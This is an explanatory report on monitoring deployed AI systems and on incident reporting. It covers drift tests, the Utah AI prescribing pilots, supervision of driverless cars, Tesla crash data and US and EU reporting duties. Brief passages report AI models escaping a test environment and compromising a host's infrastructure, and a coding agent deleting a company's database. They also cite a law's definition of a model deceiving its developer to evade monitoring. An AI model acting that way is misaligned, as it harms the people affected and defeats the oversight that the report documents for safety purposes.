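Making an alarm more sensitive also produces more false alarms. In a service that handles 100,000 conversations a day, 10 of them harmful, a classifier that flags 90% of the harmful conversations and 1% of the harmless ones would raise 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Staff would read more than a hundred alerts for each real problem. People also tire of alerts. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, a review of AI safety in health care, report that clinicians accept fewer alerts as notifications repeat. Doctors performing colonoscopies likewise responded less to an AI system's prompts as the prompts continued.

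Complaints can reveal faults that no alarm covers. On September 23, 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) received a petition, with three links to videos, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis break the speed limit in active school zones. The agency opened a review on October 9 to decide whether to grant the petition (NHTSA, 2026). Its file lists four reports about an estimated 1,000 vehicles, and no crashes.

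We cannot tell from those four reports how often the cars speed, because nobody knows how many school zones they passed without a camera nearby. People also have to recognise a fault before they can complain about it, and a rejected job applicant may never learn that software made the decision. When many people are each harmed slightly, each may have too little reason to complain. Sidhu and colleagues add that mature high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

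### A drift test by hand

An operator can look for distribution shift without knowing whether any single answer was right. Take an imaginary app that assesses photographs of skin. In its trials, 50% of the photographs came from daylight, 30% from indoor lighting and 20% from dim rooms. Last week it received 100 photographs: 40 in daylight, 30 indoors and 30 in dim rooms. A chi-squared test checks whether chance could easily explain the difference:

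1. If nothing had changed, the expected counts would be 50, 30 and 20.
2. For each group, square the gap between the actual and expected counts and divide by the expected count. This gives (40 − 50)² ÷ 50 = 2 for daylight, (30 − 30)² ÷ 30 = 0 for indoor lighting and (30 − 20)² ÷ 20 = 5 for dim rooms.
3. Add the results: 2 + 0 + 5 = 7.
4. Compare the total with what chance would produce. With three groups, chance alone gives a total above 5.99 only 5% of the time, and a total of 7 or more about 3% of the time. The test therefore signals a shift.

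The operator should now find out how well the app works in dim light, which the test cannot show.

The result depends heavily on the number of photographs. The same percentages in only 50 photographs would give a total of 3.5, too low to raise an alarm. With 10,000 photographs, a shift of one percentage point from daylight to dim rooms would again give a total of 7. The test can therefore raise alarms about unimportant changes at a large service and miss important ones at a small service. An operator who runs the test every week should also expect two or three false alarms a year.

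The same arithmetic works on outputs, such as the shares of cases that the app rates mild, moderate or severe. Checking outputs would catch a software update that makes the app rate far more cases as severe. Neither check catches a change in which answers are right. If new research showed that a common treatment was harmful, the photographs and recommendations could look the same as before, even though every recommendation of that treatment would now be wrong.

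### Checking against what happened later

Comparing predictions with later outcomes can expose errors that a drift test misses. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a model that the US Veterans Health Administration used nationally. Over time it produced more false positives, and a smaller share of its positive predictions were correct. In a separate study, the performance of a model that predicts acute kidney injury drifted unevenly, and updating the model could improve it.

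Operators often learn outcomes late, and sometimes never. A lender whose software rejects an applicant does not learn whether that person would have repaid. A hospital that successfully treats a flagged patient can't easily tell whether the warning was correct, because the patient recovers either way. Comparing predictions with outcomes works best when nobody acts on the predictions, which is one reason to run a new system alongside existing practice before letting it affect decisions.

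### Utah's staged audits

When outcomes are slow to appear or ambiguous, an operator can have an expert review a sample of decisions. A pilot that began in Utah in October 2026 reduces that review in stages. In the pilot, an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes topical acne treatments without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from preapproved treatment pathways, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

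The last column of this table uses the rule of three from the previous section to give the highest error rate that would still be plausible if the physicians found nothing wrong.

| Stage | Physician review | Upper bound after a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Every prescription, before the patient receives it | 3 ÷ 100 = 3% |
| Up to the 500th patient | Every prescription, afterwards | 3 ÷ 500 = 0.6% for all 500 |
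| Later patients | A weekly sample | 3 ÷ 50 = 6% for a sample of 50 |

A sample of 50 with no errors is therefore still consistent with an error rate of about 6%. Error-free samples from later weeks add to the evidence, provided the system and its patients stay much the same. Ten such samples together would bring the upper bound back down to 0.6%.

Sampling usually catches common faults but often misses rare ones. If 10% of prescriptions were flawed, a sample of 50 would almost certainly include at least one flawed prescription. If 2% were flawed, the sample would include none about 36% of the time, and if 0.1% were flawed, it would include none about 95% of the time. To detect rare harms, the pilot depends mainly on patients' reports of side effects.

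Accounts of the details differ. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which draws on the company's blog post, reports that two physicians independently approve each of the first 100 prescriptions. It describes the last stage as a review of 10% of each month's prescriptions, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician. To advance to the next stage, the company needs written approval from the state, 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. Those targets are loose because there are only 100 patients. If the physicians agreed with exactly 95 prescriptions, the true disagreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

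The company also sends the state monthly reports. The director of Utah's AI office said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that they contain "things like the number of patients that they've served, any outcomes they've observed". Patients check in weekly through the app, which should reveal some outcomes that a physician could not see from the file.

These calculations assume that the reviewer recognises every flawed prescription. If a physician spotted only half of them, finding no flaws in a sample of 50 would be no stronger evidence than finding none in a perfect review of 25, and the upper bound would double to 12%.

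An earlier Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs, gives some idea of how consistent reviewers are. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations and asked for more information on the rest. After a second physician reviewed the disputed cases, at least one physician had approved 97% of the recommendations, so the second physician approved about two thirds of the renewals that the first had not.

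Either the first physicians were often too cautious or the second ones were often too lenient, and the agreement rate cannot show which. Reviewers also judged 31% of the AI's refusals overly cautious, and a company executive said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. If the reviewers were wrong about some of those refusals, this tuning would raise the system's agreement score but make it less safe.

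The physicians in that review worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* noted that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. The company's analyses rated the AI's disagreements with clinicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. At that point a practitioner still had to authorise every renewal, so the record reflects the combined performance of the AI and its supervisors. The *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) from Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, warned that designs of this kind make human review "episodic rather than continuous".

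### Why supervisors miss failures

People who supervise a dependable machine tend to watch it less closely, a habit known as automation complacency. This is partly reasonable, since a driver whose car has handled the last thousand junctions correctly has little evidence that the next one needs attention. A related problem is automation bias, in which people follow a machine's advice despite evidence that would otherwise have led them to the right answer.

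Complacency reduces the benefit of better software but doesn't necessarily cancel it. Suppose a hypothetical car makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles and its alert driver catches 95% of them, so one gets through every 2,000 miles. An improved version makes a mistake every 10,000 miles, but its relaxed driver catches only half, so one gets through every 20,000 miles. A hundredfold improvement in the software has made the car and driver together only ten times safer. Because the share of mistakes that drivers catch can fall as the software improves, nobody can apply a fixed "human safety factor" to a system's failure rate.

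In a randomised study of 457 clinicians cited by Sebin and Karaman Sebin, researchers gave some clinicians predictions from an AI system that was deliberately and systematically biased. The biased predictions reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations of the AI's reasoning did not significantly help clinicians recognise the bad advice.

Experiments of this kind show that bad advice can do damage, but the size of the effect depends on how bad and how frequent the advice is. Many use written cases or image-reading exercises, so they cannot show how many patients would have been harmed.

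In 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya, reviewers found actively harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 of 1,469 patient encounters. Clinicians kept 48 of these (about 42%) out of their final notes. In 118 encounters, the reviewers judged that an existing risk to the patient had been fully mitigated. Harmful recommendations that clinicians miss do not always harm patients. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days and no serious adverse event related to the AI.

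Driving researchers use silent failures, in which the software makes a mistake without warning, to study how well drivers catch errors. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), the simulated car would hit a motorcycle in every automated drive unless the driver stepped in. In *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), each driver faced six silent failures during one continuous simulated drive, three with a visible hazard and three where only surrounding cues hinted at it. Drivers had roughly ten seconds to react. The experimenters counted takeovers at other times as errors, because a driver who took over constantly would catch every failure without being a useful supervisor.

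Both designs probably make people look more vigilant than they are on the road. Participants in the first experiment received a warning that the automation might misdetect objects and cause collisions, and those in the second experienced a practice failure beforehand. A driver who meets a failure every few minutes also has good reason to keep watching, unlike an owner whose car has worked properly for six months.

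Having a person present is therefore weak evidence of oversight. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite work arguing that a supervisor also needs relevant knowledge, time to think, the authority to decide and a real opportunity to intervene. They propose that hospitals monitor how often staff follow wrong advice, how often they override the system and how long they take to check its advice. The override rate is hard to interpret alone, because a rate near zero could mean the AI is excellent or nobody is reading its output. A hospital can tell the two apart by testing staff with advice it knows to be wrong.

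### The crashes that test drivers prevented

For driverless cars, Waymo has estimated directly what its human supervisors achieved. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, examined 6.1 million miles that its cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with a trained operator behind the wheel. Whenever an operator had taken over, the researchers reconstructed what would otherwise have happened:

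1. They fed the car's recorded position, speed and sensor data into the software version it had been running, and simulated where it would have gone.
2. They checked whether that path overlapped with the recorded path of anyone else on the road.
3. If it did, they replaced the other person's recorded movements with a model of how someone in that position would have braked or swerved.
4. If the two still touched, they counted a simulated contact and estimated its severity.

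The study also covered 65,000 miles without an operator. It lists 18 actual contacts, one of them on a driverless trip, and 29 simulated ones. The cars therefore had 17 contacts with operators on board, and would have had an estimated 46 if nobody had intervened. Operators prevented an estimated 63% of those 46, lowering the rate from about 7.5 contacts per million miles to 2.8.

Most of these contacts were minor, and the researchers expected none of them to cause severe injury. The eight worst involved an actual or expected airbag deployment. Five of these were simulated, so the operators apparently prevented most of the worst contacts too.

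| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Crossing or turning paths | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Other | 2 | 4 |

The operators' success depended strongly on the type of conflict. They seem to have prevented almost every collision between crossing or turning vehicles, which an attentive person can often see coming. They prevented few rear-end collisions. In all 14 that occurred, another vehicle hit the Waymo car, usually while it was stopped, and an operator can do little about that.

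The estimate relies on Waymo's own simulations, which used proprietary models of human behaviour. Each model gave a single response to a given situation, but real drivers vary, and a slightly slower simulated driver could have turned a near miss into a contact. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that future models may give different results. The driverless trips provide almost no check on the estimate, because one contact in 65,000 miles is compatible with any rate from less than 1 to about 86 per million miles.

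The operators were also unusual supervisors because they were trained and watching the car was their whole job. Their record shows what good supervision can achieve, but we can't assume a commuter on the way home would match it.

### Why takeovers are a poor measure of safety

California's public records made the disengagement, or takeover, the best-known statistic about self-driving tests. Reporters and companies often divided the miles driven by the number of takeovers and treated the result as a safety score. The Phoenix study shows why a takeover count is a poor measure of safety. More than 99.9% of the takeovers led to no simulated contact, so counting them all would have revealed very little about the 29 that did. Those figures imply more than 29,000 takeovers in all, or at least one for every 210 miles or so.

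Many takeovers have nothing to do with danger. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that slows for a pedestrian near a crossing. The operator sees that the pedestrian does not intend to cross, takes over and resumes speed. This counts as a disengagement even though the car slowed only as a precaution. The study counted every exit from automated mode, while California's rules cover only certain safety-relevant ones, so figures collected under the two definitions are not comparable.

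The count also depends on the operator, since a nervous one takes over early and often. A company could halve its count by telling operators to wait a little longer before taking over, but this would make its cars more dangerous. Moving tests from a city centre to quiet suburbs would similarly lower the count without any change to the software.

Disengagement counts omit failures that the operator does not notice. If a car drifts towards a cyclist while its operator looks away, and the cyclist swerves in time, there is no disengagement to count. Complacent supervision therefore makes a system look better. When a company removes its operators, the count ends just when the public has the most at stake in the cars' safety.

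Individual takeovers are still useful to engineers. Waymo adds each one to a library of scenarios and tests later software against it.

### Crashes with driver assistance engaged

Ordinary drivers now supervise far more automated driving than test operators ever did, mostly in Teslas. Tesla offers two driver assistance systems, Autopilot and the more capable Full Self-Driving (FSD). Since 2021, US manufacturers have had to report certain crashes in which such a system was engaged within 30 seconds of impact. Tesla accounts for about 85% of these reports, or nearly 4,000 crashes, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, an investigation by the electric-vehicle news site Electrek (Lambert, 2026).

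The number of crashes Tesla reported each month rose during 2026, from 135 in March to 207 in May, 209 in June and 236 in July, the highest monthly total so far. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, found four fatal crashes among the July reports, with seven deaths. In the worst, a Model 3 carrying a paying passenger in Maryland turned left across the path of a motorcycle, killing the passenger and both people on the motorcycle. Tesla marked all four reports "Verified Engaged", meaning data from the car confirmed the system was on.

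That label does not establish who was at fault. The 30-second window includes crashes in which the driver had already taken over, and crashes that another road user caused. The written narrative in each report should help settle such questions, but Tesla redacts it in 99.9% of its reports. Tesla also withholds the software version and whether the system was approved for that road. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact essentially none of their narratives.

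Electrek's reporters have tried to identify the crashes in redacted reports by matching the remaining details, such as the city, the vehicle and the time, to local news and police accounts. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) linked one report to a crash that killed a school board member. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) reported three more matches. This method can show that a system was on during a known crash, but not what the system did.

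Sometimes the driver is the first to say that an automated system was involved. After a Model 3 hit a Texas house in June 2026 and killed a resident, the driver told sheriff's deputies that a driver assistance system had been in use. NHTSA opened an investigation (TechSpot, *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home*, 2026). A driver in that position has a motive to blame the car, so the vehicle's own data is important for checking the driver's account.

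These federal reports are nearly the reverse of the Phoenix study. They cover crashes that neither the software nor the driver prevented, but not the mistakes that drivers caught, so they can't be used to calculate what share of failures Tesla's drivers stop. They do show that supervision can fail even for quite basic errors. In October 2025, NHTSA began examining 2.88 million Teslas after reports that FSD had run red lights and changed lanes against the direction of traffic. Sina Auto's *US to Investigate Nearly 2.9 Million "Full Self-Driving" Teslas* (2026), a Chinese reprint of a Xinhua report, lists 58 reports, with 14 crashes and 23 people injured. In six of the crashes, the car entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle.

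A rising crash count may only reflect more driving. Lambert believes that Tesla's customers drive more miles with these systems than any other maker's, and accepts that more crashes don't necessarily mean a worse system. Tesla responds with a rate, saying that cars using FSD have nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, disputes this claim.

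The newsletter Motorhead calls Tesla's methods lax and argues that they understate crashes with FSD engaged. It counts 950 Tesla crashes with airbags deployed in the federal data for January to September 2026, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier. Of these, 414 were on city and other non-highway roads, up 186%, and 536 were on highways, up 160%. According to the newsletter, crashes grew faster than mileage, and even Tesla's own reports show a decline in miles per collision.

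Harder roads could explain only a small part of the increase. The non-highway share of FSD miles rose from 36% in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report. Even if non-highway miles had twice the crash rate of highway miles, that shift would raise the average crash rate by only about 4%.

The newsletter's comparison also has a weakness, because the federal counts cover both Autopilot and FSD, while the mileage in Tesla's safety reports covers only FSD. Outsiders cannot readily separate the two because the software version is redacted. A fair comparison with human drivers would also need similar roads, cars of similar age and the same threshold for a major collision.

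Tesla says FSD's current features require a driver's supervision. If the driver is part of the system, the nine-times figure measures the software and the driver together. Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't show how often the software would crash without supervision. Tesla treats the redacted fields as confidential business information.

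## Which failures must be reported, and to whom?

Tesla files crash reports because a federal order requires it to. Most operators of automated systems have no such duty. Where one exists, it usually depends on the type of product, the size of the developer or the amount of harm done. The table compares six of the main duties in the United States and the European Union as of December 2026.

| Duty | Who reports, and to whom | What triggers a report | Deadline | Does the public see it? | In force? |
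|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US crash order | Listed vehicle and equipment makers and operators, to NHTSA | A crash with the system engaged within 30 seconds of impact | 5 days, or monthly for lesser driverless crashes | Yes, except for up to three fields | Yes, until April 2028 |
| US medical device reporting | Manufacturers, to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA); hospitals have a narrower duty | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it recurred | 30 days, or 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection | Yes, with personal details removed | Yes |
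| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to national authorities | A serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | No duty to publish | On paper, but probably without effect until December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | No duty to publish | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier AI developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Only in anonymised yearly summaries | Yes |
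| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier AI developers, to the state | A critical safety incident, as in California | 72 hours | No duty to publish | From 2027 |

### Crashes and medical devices

The current crash order is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). It covers driver assistance systems as well as automated driving systems, which do all the driving within their operating bounds. A company has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends anyone to hospital, sets off an airbag or hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. With an automated driving system, the same deadline applies if any vehicle needs towing. Companies report less serious crashes involving automated driving systems monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, and in some cases even if it does not.

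The five days begin when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a press story or a lawsuit, even if it has not checked the facts. The penalty for a late or untruthful report can reach $27,874 a day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

These thresholds leave some large gaps. If a car using driver assistance hits a wall and does $20,000 of damage, the company need not report the crash if no airbag inflates and nobody goes to hospital. If another driver bumps a stationary driverless car and does $800 of damage, the company need not report that either, although it would have to if its own car had hit the other one.

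The 2025 version is looser than the previous one, which required companies to report serious crashes within one day and also covered driver-assistance crashes in which a vehicle was towed. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's briefing, describes some of the obligations as significantly easier. Because the change took effect in June 2025, counts from before and after that date are not directly comparable. NHTSA also warns that under the earlier versions, companies sometimes reported driver-assistance systems as automated driving systems, or the reverse.

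Medical device reporting rules long predate modern AI and apply to diagnostic software in the same way as to infusion pumps. Unusually, manufacturers must report a malfunction that hurt nobody if the same fault would be likely to cause a death or serious injury if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but not malfunctions.

### What the EU's delay changed

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. High-risk systems include those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, education and biometrics, and those that serve as safety components of regulated products. An organisation that only uses such a system must tell the provider, and draft guidance gives it 24 hours to do so, according to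 the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

Article 73 began to apply on August 2, 2026. A few days earlier, an EU amendment took effect that postponed the rules on which systems count as high-risk until December 2, 2027 for the listed sensitive areas and August 2, 2028 for regulated products. The amendment did not change Article 73's own date, but the article's duty falls on providers of high-risk systems and has little effect until the high-risk rules apply. The most natural reading is therefore that nobody has to file an Article 73 report until December 2027.

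Many products may stay outside the rules for longer. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), another law firm's summary, explains that if a company lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same design without new obligations. A diagnostic tool launched in early 2028 could remain exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

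Article 55 is already in force and covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most powerful language models. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office gained the power to enforce such duties on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later. A voluntary code of practice turns "without undue delay" into deadlines of two to fifteen days.

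A prominent early case came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers it reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

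In November, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, including how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The request suggests that the companies' reports had not given the Commission a complete count.

### The laws for frontier developers

California's SB 53 applies to developers of the largest models. Sidhu and colleagues list the four events that it defines as critical safety incidents:

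1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves this term for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
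4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The fourth event must be reported even if no one has been hurt. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition, which replaced an earlier draft's threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The governor's office announced the 72-hour deadline when the law was signed in December 2025.

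In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found no AI-specific reporting mandate anywhere else as of May 2026. They add that EU reports go to different authorities and that no one is required to combine or publish them.

### Incidents, hazards and serious incidents

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, wrote the most widely used definitions of AI incidents and hazards. Nobody has to report anything to the OECD, but lawmakers and database operators borrow its wording. It defines an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to one of four kinds of harm. An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident" (quoted in Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025, *Incident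 Analysis for AI Agents*).

The EU's definition of a serious incident has the same structure but mostly sets a higher bar:

| Kind of harm | OECD: AI incident | EU: serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Injury or harm to the health of a person or group | Death, or serious harm to a person's health |
| Critical infrastructure | Disruption of its management and operation | Serious and irreversible disruption of its management or operation |
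| Rights | Violation of human rights, or breach of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights | Breach of EU-law obligations protecting fundamental rights |
| Property and surroundings | Harm to property, communities or the environment | Serious harm to property or the environment |

EU law has no category equivalent to a hazard, and its wording is open to dispute. A regional power cut that engineers repair after a day is serious, but a company could argue that it was not irreversible. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad criticism from industry that many of the terms are vague or undefined, which makes it hard to design a compliance procedure.

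### A school bus, a diagnostic tool and a database

Suppose a driverless car passes a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing, and no child is crossing. This is a hazard under the OECD's definition, but it is not reportable under the US crash order, which applies only when there is a physical impact. If the car had made another driver swerve into a lamp post, the company would have had to report that, even though its own car touched nothing. Article 73 of the EU AI Act would not require a report in either case, because the EU regulates motor vehicles under separate laws and exempts them from most of the Act.

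A few local rules go further. Since July 2026, a California police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. Otherwise, regulators depend on cameras and complaints to learn of incidents, as with the petition about Tesla's robotaxis in school zones. NHTSA can open an investigation into such incidents even if there was no crash.

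The diagnostic tool is harder to classify because no single event marks its failure. Suppose the manufacturer states that the tool finds 90% of cancers, but over a year this slips to 84%. A hospital with 50 cancer patients a year would expect the tool to miss five at the old rate and eight at the new one. Even at the old rate, chance alone would produce eight or more misses in about 12% of years, so the hospital has little reason to suspect a fault. Across a hundred such hospitals, misses would rise from about 500 to 800, an increase far too large to be due to chance. Probably only the manufacturer could see that increase, and only if it collects the hospitals' results.

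If the manufacturer notices the decline, US rules probably require a report, because a tool that no longer meets its specification has malfunctioned and missing more cancers could cause deaths. If the manufacturer doesn't check, the tool's performance can decline for a year without a report. In the EU, draft guidance from the European Commission interprets malfunction broadly. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* lists "significant drops in accuracy" among the guidance's examples. But Article 73 of the AI Act limits reports on medical devices to breaches of fundamental rights and leaves injuries to separate medical device law.

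That older law suits this case better than any of the six duties in the first table. It counts a deterioration in a device's performance as an incident, and it requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in incidents that are not individually serious. It can therefore reveal a slow decline, provided that someone counts the incidents.

The third case is an AI agent that deletes a company's database, as Replit's coding assistant did. The deletion probably meets the OECD's definition of an incident, if lost data counts as harm to property. None of the American duties applies, because nobody was injured and the loss was far below $1 billion. In the EU, an ordinary coding agent is not a high-risk system, so Article 73 would not cover it even in 2028. If the agent ran on one of the most powerful models, the model's provider might have to report the deletion under Article 55,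 but only if it caused "serious" harm to property.

An authority may still learn of the deletion through data protection law. If the database held personal data about people in the EU, its destruction could count as a data breach, which the company would normally have to report to a data protection authority within 72 hours. The report would be filed alongside reports of stolen laptops and misdirected emails, and might not mention AI.

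### How severity is graded

Most of these regimes set reporting deadlines according to severity. Under Article 73, a provider has 15 days to report most serious incidents, 10 days for a death, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A shorter deadline for infrastructure than for a death makes sense because the harm from a disruption may still be spreading. California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger works the same way. EU providers can file an incomplete report first and finish it later.

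Apart from the exceptions already described, the grade depends on the outcome, which luck heavily influences. A driverless car that runs a red light need not be reported unless it hits something, although an engineer looking for the fault would want to know either way. The FDA's rule on malfunctions is better in this respect because it depends on what the fault would be likely to do if it happened again. A similar rule for cars would make the school bus case reportable.

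Leaving near misses unreported also delays the discovery of faults. Suppose a fleet illegally passes ten stopped school buses a week, and one pass in 5,000 injures a child. On average, the first injury would come after 500 weeks, or almost ten years, but a record of near misses would show ten events in the first week. The record would also soon show whether a software update had worked, because a drop from about 40 passes to four over four weeks would be obvious. Four weeks without an injury would be almost no evidence that the update had worked, since injuries were already very unlikely in any four-week period.

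Near misses are a useful warning only if they share a cause with the accidents people want to prevent. They are also hard to count consistently. Sidhu and colleagues list two problems as unsolved: how to distinguish a near miss from an incident, and whether to count a recurring failure once or many times. The fleet's ten passes, for example, could count as ten events or as one software fault.

### How aviation collects near misses

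In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to spread such warnings. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, pays for it, but the space agency NASA runs it, because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the body that could take away their licences. It works as follows:

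1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA a description of what went wrong.
2. NASA's analysts read it, and may call the reporter for details.
3. They remove anything that could identify the reporter and add the account to a public database. If the hazard is urgent, they alert the FAA and others who can act on it.

The FAA does not use these reports to punish anyone, except where they concern accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it will also generally waive the penalty for someone who reported the violation to NASA within ten days, provided the violation was not deliberate and the person has a clean recent record.

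The system can reveal that a procedure is confusing, but not how often it confuses crews, because reporting is voluntary and the promise of a waiver encourages people to report some kinds of mistake more than others. NASA cautions against using the report counts as rates.

The most useful evidence about an AI failure is often too sensitive to publish. Ezell and colleagues want investigators of agent failures to have the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and details of the tools it used. The logs can include a user's browsing history and the agent's written reasoning, which public databases rarely contain. A trusted body outside the regulator could examine this material in confidence and publish only the lessons learned from the failure.

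Copying the incentive would be harder. A pilot knows what happened in the cockpit and personally risks a licence. When an AI agent fails, the customer may see the damage while the developer holds the logs. The developer also often has more to fear from lawsuits and lost business than from a regulator's fine, and no single AI regulator can waive penalties across a whole industry as the FAA can. Individual engineers are perhaps the closest equivalent to pilots, but they would need protection from their employers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends clear protections for whistleblowers.

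### The dispute over wider duties

The main argument for wider duties is that testing cannot find everything. Bommasani and colleagues point out that even perfectly designed safety policies would not prevent every substantial harm, and that existing regulators could often act on reports without new powers over AI. Reports would also show where their existing powers fall short. Without compulsory reports, researchers have to rely mainly on public sources such as the press. Mengesha and colleagues note that these sources favour dramatic events reported in English over slow and widespread harm. They would miss a case like the failing diagnostic tool.

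Companies object to the cost of reporting, particularly when one event triggers several duties. A bank, for example, might have to report the same failure under financial, data protection and AI rules. The EU has partly addressed this in Article 73, which requires providers of listed high-risk systems that already have equivalent reporting duties to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

Legal exposure is harder to remove. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, according to the Commission, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But an injured person's lawyer can still look for facts in it. Article 73 also forbids a provider, until it has told the authorities, from investigating in ways that alter the system and could obscure the cause. An engineer who wants to repair a dangerous fault at once may therefore have to wait for a colleague to send the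 first report.

The objection about trivial reports is sound if the duty to report covers every suspected failure. The imaginary chatbot service in the previous section produced about 1,000 false alarms a day. If its operator had to report them all, that one company would send a regulator about 365,000 useless reports a year. The FDA already receives more than two million medical device reports a year. NHTSA said it cut its own reporting requirements partly to collect useful information more efficiently.

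This is a good argument against full reports on minor failures, but not against counting them. A company could file a detailed report on each serious incident and a monthly total of near misses in a few defined categories, such as illegal passes of school buses or deletions the user did not authorise. Bommasani and colleagues consider thresholds imperfect but necessary, and advise governments to revise them as the technology changes. Monthly totals would help a regulator see when a threshold was too high.

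The totals would be far more useful alongside a measure of exposure, but the crash order does not require fleet mileage. Many operators already record miles, scans or tasks to bill their customers, so adding those figures to a monthly report would take little extra work.

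## What do public incident databases record, and what do they miss?

Where no law requires reports, the main public records of AI failures are two databases of press coverage. The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, relies on volunteers and editors, while the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software that scans the news.

### From news story to database entry

The AI Incident Database is built from articles that people submit. Editors decide whether each article describes an incident and, if so, whether to add it to an existing entry or create a new one. They define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm "where an AI system is implicated", so the database includes near misses and unproven accusations. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most of these contributors submit articles they happen to read, though some use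 keyword alerts or translation software to find more.

The OECD's monitor starts with a commercial service, Event Registry, which groups news articles into events and passes on those that involve AI. A language model then labels each event as an incident, a hazard or irrelevant. The software groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a story that returns to the news a month later, when someone files a lawsuit, can become a second entry. The OECD accepts in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* that the monitor probably covers only some incidents, and plans to add public submissions and court rulings.

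| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Submissions, mostly news articles | Automated news feed in several languages |
| Who decides what counts | Human editors | A language model |
| How reports are merged | Editors match them by hand | Software groups articles from the same few days |
| Size in spring 2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
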